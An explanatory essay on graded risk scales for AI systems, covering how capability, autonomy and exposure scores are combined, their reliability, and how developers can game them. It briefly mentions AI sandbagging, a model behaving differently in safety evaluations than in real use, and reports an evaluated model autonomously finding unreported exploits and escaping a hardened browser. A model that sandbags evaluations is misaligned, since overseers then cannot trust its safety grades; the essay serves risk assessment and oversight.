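# Graded risk scores for AI systems across several dimensions, and how they are gamed

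## What a graded risk scale measures and how it is judged

A graded risk scale rates how dangerous something is in ordered steps, such as 1 to 4 or low to critical. Doctors, auditors and software engineers have long used such scales. Companies, regulators and researchers now write them for AI, especially for AI agents, which take actions (editing a file, making a payment) as well as producing text. Most of these scales rate several dimensions, which are separate properties such as how capable a system is or how much it does without approval. A rule then turns the ratings into a score, a level or a duty.

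One row of the scale in *MI9* (2025), a governance scheme for agents, grades an agent's planning from 0 to 3. Single actions get a 0, plans of two or three steps with fixed logic get a 1, and longer plans with branches or parallel steps get a 2. An agent that revises its plans as it goes and generates its own sub-goals gets a 3. The assessor compares the system with these descriptions and picks a number.

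### What the assessor rates

A rating may apply to a model, a deployed system, a single vulnerability or a single action. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests what a model can do in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement, and compares the results with two levels in each field, High and Critical. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) grades a finished agent inside an organisation on twelve dimensions, including which data it reads, which systems it reaches and whether anyone can undo its actions. Security specialists often grade one vulnerability at a time, for example with the scoring system from OWASP, a software-security foundation. *AURA* (2025) scores a single action in a particular context.

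A grade for a model does not carry over to the systems that people build on it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk depends on both the model and the setting in which it runs, including who has access to it. Grades for deployed systems also go out of date. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for banks, points out that a vendor can change the model underneath an agent the day after a bank validates the agent.

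The three most common dimensions for rating a single system are capability (what the system can do), autonomy (how far it acts without a person approving each step) and misuse exposure (how easily people who intend harm can reach and use its abilities). In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the case for rating capability and autonomy separately. They describe an agent asked to research the economic effects of generative AI, and vary only the user's role, so the agent's model, tools and abilities stay the same. At the lowest of their five levels, the user plans the work and the agent helps on demand, while at the highest the user only observes. Conversely, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised is very autonomous and can do very little.

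Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned this distinction into an approval procedure at ExxonMobil. Reviewers grade capability from C1 to C5 and permitted autonomy from A1 to A5, and the capability grade sets only the maximum autonomy. An advanced coding agent at C4 can be allowed up to A4, but reviewers can hold it at A2, where it gives advice and people do the work.

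Exposure needs its own rating because a model available only to vetted customers poses a different risk from the same model offered as a free download, even though it is equally autonomous. Exposure also calls for different remedies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) pairs intentional misuse with customer identity checks and detection of malicious use, and accidents with accountability mechanisms and analysis of past failures. Similarly, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to consider a model's propensities (such as its tendency to hallucinate) and affordances as well as its capabilities.

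The separation is less clean in practice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so an assessor may count the same fact twice, once as autonomy and once as capability. Murphy and Matthews (2026) face the same problem with the 64 observable factors in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, and argue that small overlaps barely change a score made by addition. That is plausible with 64 factors, but on a scale with only three dimensions, an overlap between two of them could affect two-thirds of the score.

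### What the score is for

The least demanding use of a score is ranking. For example, a bank with seventeen AI agents and two reviewers needs only a rough order to decide which agents to look at first.

A scale used to assign duties also needs thresholds, the points at which a duty, restriction or label changes. Liu and colleagues attach audit logs and basic human oversight to their Low tier, kill switches to Medium and third-party validation to High. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

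The most consequential use is permission. In the procedure that Zheng and colleagues describe, reviewers who find the risk unacceptable even at A1 must send the application back for redesign. A top grade need not amount to a veto, though. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, the company placed a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. Two days later it released that model, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. The grade triggered duties, and the release went ahead. (The 2025 wording may not have governed that launch: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that a revision was under way.)

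All three uses depend on whether the score describes the risk before or after safeguards. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards are counted, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. OpenAI first assesses the full extent of what a model can do, then whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Other scales give mitigation credit, a reduction in the score for safeguards the assessor says are in place.

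The line between the two is hard to hold. Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate what they call an inherent risk score for each agent:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Here I is potential impact from 1 to 10, A is autonomy from 1 to 5, and T is a score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. An agent with R of 28.5 or more goes into Tier 1, the strictest; one below 15.2 goes into Tier 3. In their simulated inventory, an agent that executes trades has I = 10, A = 5 and T = 13, which gives 35.2 and Tier 1. An autonomy grade of 1 means that a person approves every action, which is a safeguard. Adding this approval step to the trading agent, with everything else unchanged, lowers R to 11.2, which is Tier 3. (The impact grade would probably fall too, since the benchmark for a 10 assumes no human confirmation.) So the "inherent" score already includes a large reduction for a safeguard. If the traders later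 start clicking "approve" without reading, the risk rises again but R does not change.

### How the rule for combining grades changes the answer

Grades from 1 to 4 form an ordinal scale, meaning the steps have an order but no fixed distance between them. The *MI9* descriptions don't specify whether moving from 0 to 1 adds as much danger as moving from 2 to 3. Arithmetic on such grades assumes distances that the scale doesn't define.

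Suppose an assessor rates two systems from 1 to 4 on capability, autonomy and exposure. System A scores 4, 1, 1. It is extremely capable, but a person approves each step and only a few vetted users have access to it. System B scores 2, 2, 2 and is middling on all three.

| Rule | System A (4, 1, 1) | System B (2, 2, 2) | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Product | 4 | 8 | B |
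| Maximum | 4 | 2 | A |

Each rule reflects an assumption about how harm happens. The sum is a compensatory rule, meaning that a low rating on one dimension can offset a high one on another. Here, A's tight controls exactly offset its extra capability. The product treats harm as requiring all the dimensions together, so great capability adds little to the score if almost nobody can access the system and it never acts on its own. The maximum suits someone who expects controls to fail. If a thief copies system A, its exposure grade of 1 no longer applies, but its capability grade of 4 still does.

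The ranking also depends on the labels. Relabelling the four steps 1, 2, 4 and 8 keeps their order, but A now leads on the sum by 10 to 6 and the products tie at 8. Only the maximum ranks the two systems as it did before. The scores alone therefore don't determine which system is riskier, and choosing the rule requires a judgement about risk.

Published scales combine dimension scores in different ways. Murphy and Matthews add them. Narayanan and Nagaraj multiply impact by autonomy and then add the score for tools. Liu and colleagues score each dimension from 1 to 3 and put a system in the High tier if any dimension scores 3, so that averaging cannot hide a serious risk. They also calculate an average, which they say helps to separate Medium from Low. As published, however, the average never affects the tier, because a system with no 3s is Low if every dimension scores 1 and Medium otherwise.

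### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated scoring, by the same or different assessors, gives the same result. The plainest measure is exact agreement, the percentage of cases in which two assessors pick the same grade. It flatters any scale on which nearly everything gets the same grade, since two people who both write "low" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

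κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share that chance would produce, given how often each assessor uses each grade. Say that two assessors grade 100 systems low or high and agree on 90. If each calls half the systems high, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If each calls only ten systems high, chance would give 82%, and kappa drops to about 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses, which makes sense on an ordered scale.

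Two other statistics also measure agreement between assessors. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the systems, rather than from differences between assessors or from noise. It assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of assessors and with missing ratings, and it can count a two-step disagreement as worse than a one-step disagreement.

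Validity is how far a score measures the risk it claims to measure. Researchers usually ask about it in three ways:

- Content validity: do the questions cover the risk? A scale for agents with no question about access to payment systems has a hole in it.
- Construct validity: does the score behave as the concept should? An autonomy score that rises whenever a model does better on benchmarks, with no change in how often it asks for approval, is probably measuring capability.
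- Predictive validity: do systems with higher grades go on to cause more harm?

A scale can be reliable without being valid, because assessors can all agree on the wrong score. Murphy and Matthews replace questions like "how likely is a bias incident?" with questions that have checkable answers, such as whether anyone has tested for bias. This should help assessors agree, but their agreement is not evidence that the answers predict incidents.

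A test may also be valid in only one direction. Mougan and colleagues discuss HonestCyberEval, a cybersecurity test that points the model to the code containing the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success on the test is only a weak sign of danger.

### Gaming, error and neglect

Gaming means changing the score, or what is scored, without changing the risk. Narayanan and Nagaraj worry about one form of it, inflated tool counts, and claim to prove that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. Their proof shows only that an agent can't reach Tier 2 on tool points alone, because these are capped at 8. Tool points can still raise the tier of an agent that also scores on other dimensions. The simulated agent that values collateral gets 12.6 points from impact and autonomy, and its 3.2 points from tools bring the total to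 15.8, just above the Tier 2 threshold.

A developer could exploit this to get the lighter tier. The formula counts the tools on a declared list, and each tool that can make reversible changes adds 2.5 to T. If the collateral agent has two such tools, registering them as one lowers R to 14.8. This puts the agent in Tier 3, where the bank needs 50 sampled reasoning records instead of 200 to set a baseline, although the agent can still do everything it could before.

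Honest error can produce the same low grade. Murphy and Matthews list common causes, including optimism and anchoring on the first estimate an assessor heard. They treat incentives separately. For example, a high rating may delay a launch or oblige a team to pay for more controls. Shading, which means choosing the more convenient of two defensible ratings, falls between error and outright manipulation. An assessor who is unsure whether to rate autonomy 2 or 3 isn't lying if they write 2 because the launch is on Friday.

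A single low grade is rarely enough to tell which of these causes produced it. A general tendency towards low grades also proves little, because optimism has the same effect. Checking whether the tendency grows when something depends on the result gives better evidence.

A risk score can also mislead when the assessor records the test result accurately, because a model may perform significantly differently in a safety evaluation than under real conditions. OpenAI lists this ability, called "sandbagging", among those it studies.

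An organisation can also ignore a correct grade, by deploying the system anyway or never installing the controls that the grade calls for. Clearer descriptions of each step might reduce honest grading errors, but they would not prevent this.

People who design and criticise these scales fall roughly into four camps. The first wants to add the dimensions into one composite score, as Canada's questionnaire for automated government decisions does, because officials can compare and act on a single number. The second wants a separate grade for each dimension, so that a low risk grade on one cannot offset a high risk grade on another. The third draws on the mathematical critique of risk matrices (grids of likelihood against impact) and wants to replace grades with estimates of the probability of specified harms. The fourth thinks the design of the scale matters less than who does the scoring and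 what that person stands to gain from a low grade.

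## The case for adding the dimensions into one score

The case for a composite score is that people combine the dimensions anyway, and a written rule does it more consistently and openly. Suppose a security chief has to decide whether to review a customer chatbot, a résumé screener or a trading agent first. Even if each system has separate grades for capability, autonomy and exposure, she still has to weigh those grades against each other. She can do this in her head, perhaps differently from one day to the next, or write down a rule and apply it to all three systems.

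A single score also lets people compare systems that have little in common. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing frameworks leave engineers unable to tell whether a chatbot that makes things up is more dangerous than a recommender whose accuracy is drifting. Governments can also attach duties to a score, such as requiring peer review above a certain level. A department that dislikes its score then has to dispute a particular answer behind it instead of a general impression.

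### Formulas against expert judgement

Psychologists have compared written rules with expert judgement since the 1950s, mostly in predictions about people. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl collected studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted the same outcome, such as success in training, recovery from psychosis or a return to crime. He counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he judged their relevance, and the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one.

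*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, in a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. "Mechanical" prediction means using any fixed rule to combine the data. Such rules were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experience did not close the gap, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material. The rules' advantage is modest and ties are common, but when the two methods tie, the rule is still preferable if it is easier to apply and check.

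Many of those rules had weights that researchers had fitted to past cases with known outcomes. Designers of scales for AI agents rarely have such a record, so Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) is more relevant, because Dawes tested weights that had not been fitted. One of his data sets came from the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where an admissions committee had rated applicants and teaching staff later rated the same people as students. The committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 with the later ones. Dawes put the applicants' test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their previous college on a common scale and added them with equal weights. That sum correlated 0.48 with the teaching staff's ratings. Random weights with the right sign gave an average correlation of 0.39, and the best possible weights, calculated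 afterwards from the same data, gave 0.54.

So the exact weights mattered much less than one might expect. The committee lost accuracy when it combined the facts. Dawes thought people were good at knowing which facts to look for but bad at combining them. If the same is true of people assessing AI systems, a plain sum of grades for autonomy, tool access and exposure could be more accurate than a reviewer's overall impression, even though nobody knows the right weights.

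This argument may not hold for AI scales, though. Dawes could use the later ratings to check that each of his predictors pointed the right way, but the designers of AI scales mostly rely on their own opinions about which properties are dangerous. Also, if the reviewer's grade for autonomy is wrong, adding it to two other grades won't correct it.

A fixed rule can at least set in advance how much weight evidence gets relative to opinion. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the latest edition of a well-known list of security risks in language-model applications gives practitioners' votes 75% of the weight and 6,639 recorded incidents the other 25%. Misinformation climbed two places because it ranked near the top in the incident record, although voters had ranked it near the bottom. Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) stayed first despite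 few recorded incidents. The project leads attribute the low count to teams working so hard to block it that few successful attacks reach the databases. That is plausible, but it also means that incident counts are a poor measure of the best-defended risks, and a composite score that gave those counts more weight would have the same problem.

### Canada's questionnaire

The longest-running official example is Canada's. Federal departments must fill in a questionnaire before they automate administrative decisions, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in a page dated May 2026, sets out the arithmetic. There are 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, put the project in one of four levels:

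- Level I (little to no impact): 0% to 25%
- Level II (moderate): 26% to 50%
- Level III (high): 51% to 75%
- Level IV (very high): 76% to 100%

The level then determines what the department must do, including the type of peer review and how closely people must be involved in the decisions. Only a new assessment with updated information can lower the level; installing those measures does not. Departments complete the form at the start of design and again before launch, and must publish the final version.

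A project that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more, has 15% deducted from its raw risk score. A project with 61 gets no deduction. A project with 49 risk points has 29% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. If it also has 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 41.65, which is just under 25% of the maximum and puts it at Level I. A project with all 169 risk points still has 85% of the maximum after the deduction and stays at Level IV, so mitigation points can't lower the level of the highest-scoring projects.

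Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for example, covers a machine-learning model that sorts a backlog of unemployment-benefit claims awaiting recalculation. About 300,000 such recalculations have arrived each year since 2013, and during the pandemic the number passed 1.7 million. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases and give its officers the rest.

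The assessment comes from an earlier version of the form and prints no maximum scores. Against the current maxima, the points look like this:

| Area | Current questions | Current maximum | Points for the claims model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 0 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 9 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 18 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 30 |

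Thirty points out of 169 is about 18%, which matches the Level I rating on the results page. The model's 29 mitigation points would be 38% of the current maximum, far below what the deduction requires, and the results page shows no deduction. At Level I, the department does not have to get a peer review or notify claimants, and the system may make decisions without direct human involvement. The department must still publish a general explanation of how the system works.

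The strongest argument for the composite is that critics can check the public answers behind it, some of which look weak. The department describes the worst case as a claimant who was owed a higher rate and whose file the model wrongly marks "no change", yet it rates the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". It repeats the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to justify its ratings on how long the effects last, on rights and freedoms, and on equality, dignity and privacy. Two other answers are hard to reconcile, since the department gets four risk points for connecting the model to other IT systems and one mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other.

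A critic can then check whether any of this changes the outcome. The model is 14 points short of 26%, so removing the doubtful mitigation point makes no difference to the outcome, and the impact ratings would have to rise a good deal to change it. A critic couldn't make the same check on an official's statement that the system seemed low-risk.

In the same document, eight points of the sum come from two answers, that the model uses several sources of data and that it connects to other systems. The five ratings of harm to rights, dignity, health, income and the environment together add five. The current form weights the areas similarly, with 55 points available for data and 52 for impact. The government says it weighted each question by the level of risk involved and developed the tool from best practices and consultation. That is a reasonable start, but it is not the kind of check that Dawes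 had.

If the answer to a question is unknown, the assessor must select the option with the lowest score. This instruction is harder to defend, because a team that hasn't found out how its system behaves can get a lower risk level than a team that has. Likewise, the online form for the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, in the version the benefits department used, displays Level 1 and a score of 0 before anyone has answered a question.

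### OWASP's score for flaws in agents

The most widely used composite is software security's Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a forum of incident-response teams, publishes it, and SC Media's *CVSS 4.0 keys-in on threat intelligence metrics and OT, ICS and IoT* reports that nearly all security teams use it. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether the attack needs an account or a user who clicks on something, and how badly it would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0, released in November 2023, has separate questions about damage to connected systems.

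CVSS does not measure what an AI agent could do with a flaw once an attacker has triggered it. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw that lets an attacker run unauthorised queries. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) therefore starts from the CVSS score and adds an uplift for the agent. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and the security vendor Spektion still listed it as the current version in the middle of the year.

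The assessor rates ten factors: whether the agent acts without approval, how powerful its tools are, whether plain language steers it, how much it relies on signals from its surroundings, how much its behaviour varies, how hard its decisions are to trace, how long it remembers, whether it can change identity, whether it works with other agents and whether it can modify itself. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1. For autonomy, 0 means that a person is always in the loop, 0.5 that the agent acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work, and 1 that it acts alone in live or critical systems. Then:

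uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the gap between the flaw's own score and the maximum, and the factors determine how much of that gap the agent adds to the score. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The defaults are cautious, with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no credit for safeguards unless the assessor can show that they work. OWASP's rule is better than Canada's here, because a lack of information about safeguards doesn't lower the risk score.

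In one of OWASP's examples of a cascading failure, an attacker sends a crafted message to a company's customer-service agent. That agent passes the message on without being harmed, but agents further down the line crash or corrupt data. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1, which is 2.9 points below the maximum of 10. Six of the ten factors, including autonomy, get a 1 and the other four get 0.5, for a sum of 8. The uplift is therefore 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25. With no mitigation credit, the final score is 9.35, which OWASP rounds to 9.4, and the flaw moves from High to Critical.

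Suppose the company makes a person approve every action. Autonomy drops from 1 to 0, the factor sum from 8 to 7 and the final score from 9.4 to 9.1, which is still Critical. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula for banks, which multiplies autonomy by impact, the same kind of change moved a trading agent from the strictest tier to the lightest. The results differ because of how the grades are combined. When autonomy is one of ten terms in a sum, human approval hardly changes the score, and lowers it exactly as much as no longer taking instructions in plain language would. An assessor could also count the approval step as a strong mitigation, which would lower the score to 6.1.

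Scores before mitigation are capped at 10, so a flaw can score at most 8.3 with partial mitigation and 6.7 with strong mitigation. One three-way judgement about safeguards can therefore rule out Critical, or both Critical and High, whatever the other twelve inputs are. That makes it the obvious input to manipulate for anyone who wants a lower grade. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, yet with strong mitigation the cascading failure ends at 6.3, below its starting CVSS score of 7.1. OWASP does call the 0.67 multiplier provisional and says it will adjust the figure as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

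The uplift also squeezes scores together at the top. Write k for the factor sum divided by ten, times the threat multiplier. Before mitigation, the formula is then the same as

score = (1 − k) × CVSS + k × 10

which is a weighted average of the flaw's own severity and the number 10. In the cascading-failure example k is 0.78, so the severity of the flaw supplies only 22% of the weight. OWASP's most agentic example, an agent that coordinates all the others, has a factor sum of 9.5. Any flaw in that agent would score at least 9.2 before mitigation, even one with a CVSS score close to zero.

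OWASP regards this as informative. When a flaw's score rises from 2.1 under CVSS to 7.1 under AIVSS, as in one of its examples, it advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools and memory instead of concentrating on the patch. That is sensible, but compressing the scores makes them worse at sorting findings. OWASP's ten worked examples include three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low by CVSS score, but seven Critical and three High by AIVSS score. (The examples give no mitigation credit, so real inventories should spread out more.) Only one pair of the ten changes places, with the cascading failure overtaking an impersonation attack by 9.4 to 9.3, although OWASP says the uplift can significantly reshuffle the order of findings.

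### Multiplying instead of adding

Several composites multiply, on the theory that harm needs everything to go wrong together. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) is the simplest. The alliance, an industry body, wants companies to rate each AI system or supplier on four questions: how much the business depends on it, how far it acts without approval, what it can read and change, and how much harm one bad episode could do. The risk is

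criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

The alliance describes a five-point scale, but its scoring table has three steps, Low (1), Medium (2) and High (3). A tool that suggests content to marketers gets four 1s and a score of 1. An agent that can change who has access to live systems gets 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, but its printed score is 48. A company that copies the example will copy this error. No four ratings from 1 to 3 multiply to 48, but 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 does, so the figure may be left over from a draft with five steps, though this is a guess.

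With three steps, the scale can produce only fifteen different scores between 1 and 81. A system rated Medium on every dimension gets 16, a fifth of the maximum. It is unclear whether 16 counts as medium risk, because the alliance describes its Low, Medium and High tiers through examples and never says which scores belong to each tier. The formula can rank systems, but a company that wants to assign duties by score has to set its own thresholds.

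The alliance likes multiplication because small improvements to safeguards produce large drops in the score. Lowering the access agent's autonomy from 2 to 1 halves its score, from 54 to 27. But some of that sensitivity is double counting. The alliance defines impact as the greatest plausible harm given the permissions and autonomy that the company has granted, so an assessor who lowers autonomy may also lower impact from 3 to 2. One new control would then cut the score by two thirds, to 18. Murphy and Matthews could ignore small overlaps because they added 64 factors, but the same overlaps have a large effect on a product of four.

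CORTEX is the most elaborate of these composites. Muhammad and colleagues used more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents to sort failures into 29 groups. Each group is scored by likelihood times impact, on a curve that gives severe outcomes extra weight. The score is then adjusted for the setting, the applicable regulation, technical exposure and the risk that remains after safeguards. A final layer runs simulations to show how far the score could move. Categories based on recorded incidents are better grounded than ones a committee imagines, and the simulations make the score's uncertainty explicit. But half of the case for having a score was that outsiders could see which judgement produced the result, and each added layer of adjustments makes that harder.

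### Arithmetic on ratings that have only an order

One objection to all of these formulas is that they do arithmetic on ordinal grades. OWASP calls its own AIVSS scores ordinal and tells users not to average them across findings, because the average would have no meaningful interpretation.

But the formula already averages ordinal ratings, since the factor sum divided by ten is the average of ten of them. Nobody has shown that partial autonomy is half as dangerous as full autonomy. The formula then subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the remainder by this average. If averaging is meaningless at the end of the calculation, it is hard to see why it is acceptable in the middle. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a tool for ordering AI systems by risk, is stricter and treats CVSS scores as ranked labels, which it only sorts and groups.

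OWASP replies that people should act on the severity band and ignore the decimals. A 9.4 and a 9.7 are both Critical and deserve the same urgency, while a 6.8 and a 7.2 fall into different bands and should lead to different actions. This removes a lot of false precision. For instance, the cascading failure stays in the Critical band if the value of a "partial" rating changes from 0.5 to anything between 0.2 and 0.8.

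But the bands come from the same arithmetic. In another of OWASP's examples, an employee poisons the database that a public-relations agent relies on. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8 and the agent has a factor sum of 7.5, with three of the ten factors rated partial. The resulting AIVSS score is 8.9, which is High. If "partial" were worth 0.6 instead of 0.5, the same agent and attack would score 9.0, which is Critical. OWASP also took the cut-offs between bands from CVSS for consistency, while warning that AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable. And since seven of the ten examples are Critical, a team that follows the rule about decimals cannot tell from the bands which of the seven to fix first.

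Dawes's results are a better defence of the composite score than the bands are. If equal and even random weights predicted nearly as well as the best ones, a somewhat wrong value for "partial" shouldn't ruin a score either. This is a fair point about ranking many systems, especially when the dimensions tend to rise together. They often will, since agents with powerful tools usually have memory and some autonomy too. Most reasonable weights then give roughly the same order, and a composite is a good way to decide which fifty of five hundred systems to look at first.

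This point is weaker for a single system near a threshold, or for one that scores high on some dimensions and low on others. The weights decide the result for a very capable model behind tight controls, which is also the case that worries people most. Some designers have built in an exception for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a draft scale for jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) that adds four ratings from 0 to 3. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the rating for added capability acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. OWASP instead leaves the exception to people, recommending that a committee use the scores together with "qualitative judgment" to classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk. This brings back the unaided weighing that the formula was supposed to replace.

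The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to keep the four ratings next to the total, because two suppliers with the same score can carry very different risks. On its scale, a system that the whole business depends on but that only makes recommendations can score 3 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 18, and so can a marginal agent that can act freely on live systems, at 1 × 3 × 3 × 2. The business needs a fallback for the first and tighter permissions for the second, but it can't tell which from the total alone.

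## The case for separate levels on each dimension

A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is no safer because it is bad at hacking. But if an assessor adds the two grades together, the low hacking grade keeps the total down, and anyone who sees only the total will think the model is a moderate risk. Supporters of separate levels would report both grades and let the severe one trigger its own safeguards.

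Adding scores across dimensions can also make a harmless system look dangerous. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulated bank, one agent uses 60 read-only tools to index logs and documents. Under the simplest version of their formula, which adds tool points to the product of impact and autonomy, it scores 32 and outranks the agent that values collateral, which scores 29. They address this by capping the tool points and giving them less weight. A bank that graded tool access separately would not need the cap, because a long list of harmless tools would not raise any other grade.

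Different dangers also need different safeguards. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens does not stop a thief from copying it, and checking customers' identities does not stop an agent from attacking a system nobody told it to attack.

The case for separate levels is strongest when the dimensions cover different ways to cause harm, as biology and hacking do. Capability and exposure are more like factors that contribute to the same harm. A dangerous model does less harm if few people can access it, so a low exposure grade partly offsets a high capability grade. Much of the disagreement about separate levels depends on which kind of dimension a scale contains.

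### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI separates the routes. Its Preparedness Framework deals only with "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to such harm, and a Critical one could open up unprecedented pathways. Simplified, the 2025 thresholds are:

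| Category | High | Critical | What High triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
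| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months | Security controls |

The last column follows from how each harm would happen. In biology, OpenAI mainly fears an outsider who misuses the model. A model that is good at hacking could also attack on its own, so the company wants protection before its own staff use the model on a large scale. Self-improvement happens inside the company, so refusing customers' requests would do little about it. This is presumably why High triggers only security controls in that category.

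A Critical rating in any category means that OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that the company had not yet defined those safeguards. OpenAI had to define them for Astra, and it settled on two requirements. The safeguards must stop malicious users from attacking well-defended systems with the model, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. The second requirement applies during development as well as after release.

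### What evidence sets a level

OpenAI begins with automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that a model may have crossed a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company can then order slower work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It also recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject.

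Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

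This is strong evidence of skill, but the first Critical condition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and the published examples come from browser software and one operating system. OpenAI may have more evidence than it has published, but somebody still had to decide how many systems count as "many". Keeping the levels separate avoids having to weigh hacking against biology, but each level still depends on a judgement about where its threshold lies.

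### What "treated as High" means

Testing rarely rules a capability out. OpenAI regards the result of any one-off attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or techniques may reveal more. A developer therefore needs a rule for models that might have reached a level but have not clearly done so. "Treated as High, as a precaution" means that the developer applies the safeguards for High without concluding that the model has reached that level.

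GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Astra went through the same stage at the next level, Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had Critical capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification, and that OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. The company tightened security around Astra immediately, more than three weeks before it formally placed the model at Critical.

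This is the reverse of Canada's questionnaire, where an unknown answer gets the lowest score. But precaution has drawbacks. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The label also becomes harder to interpret, because a model treated as High may have the dangerous capability, or its developer may just have been unable to rule it out. Anyone who later checks whether High models caused more harm needs to know which of these was the case.

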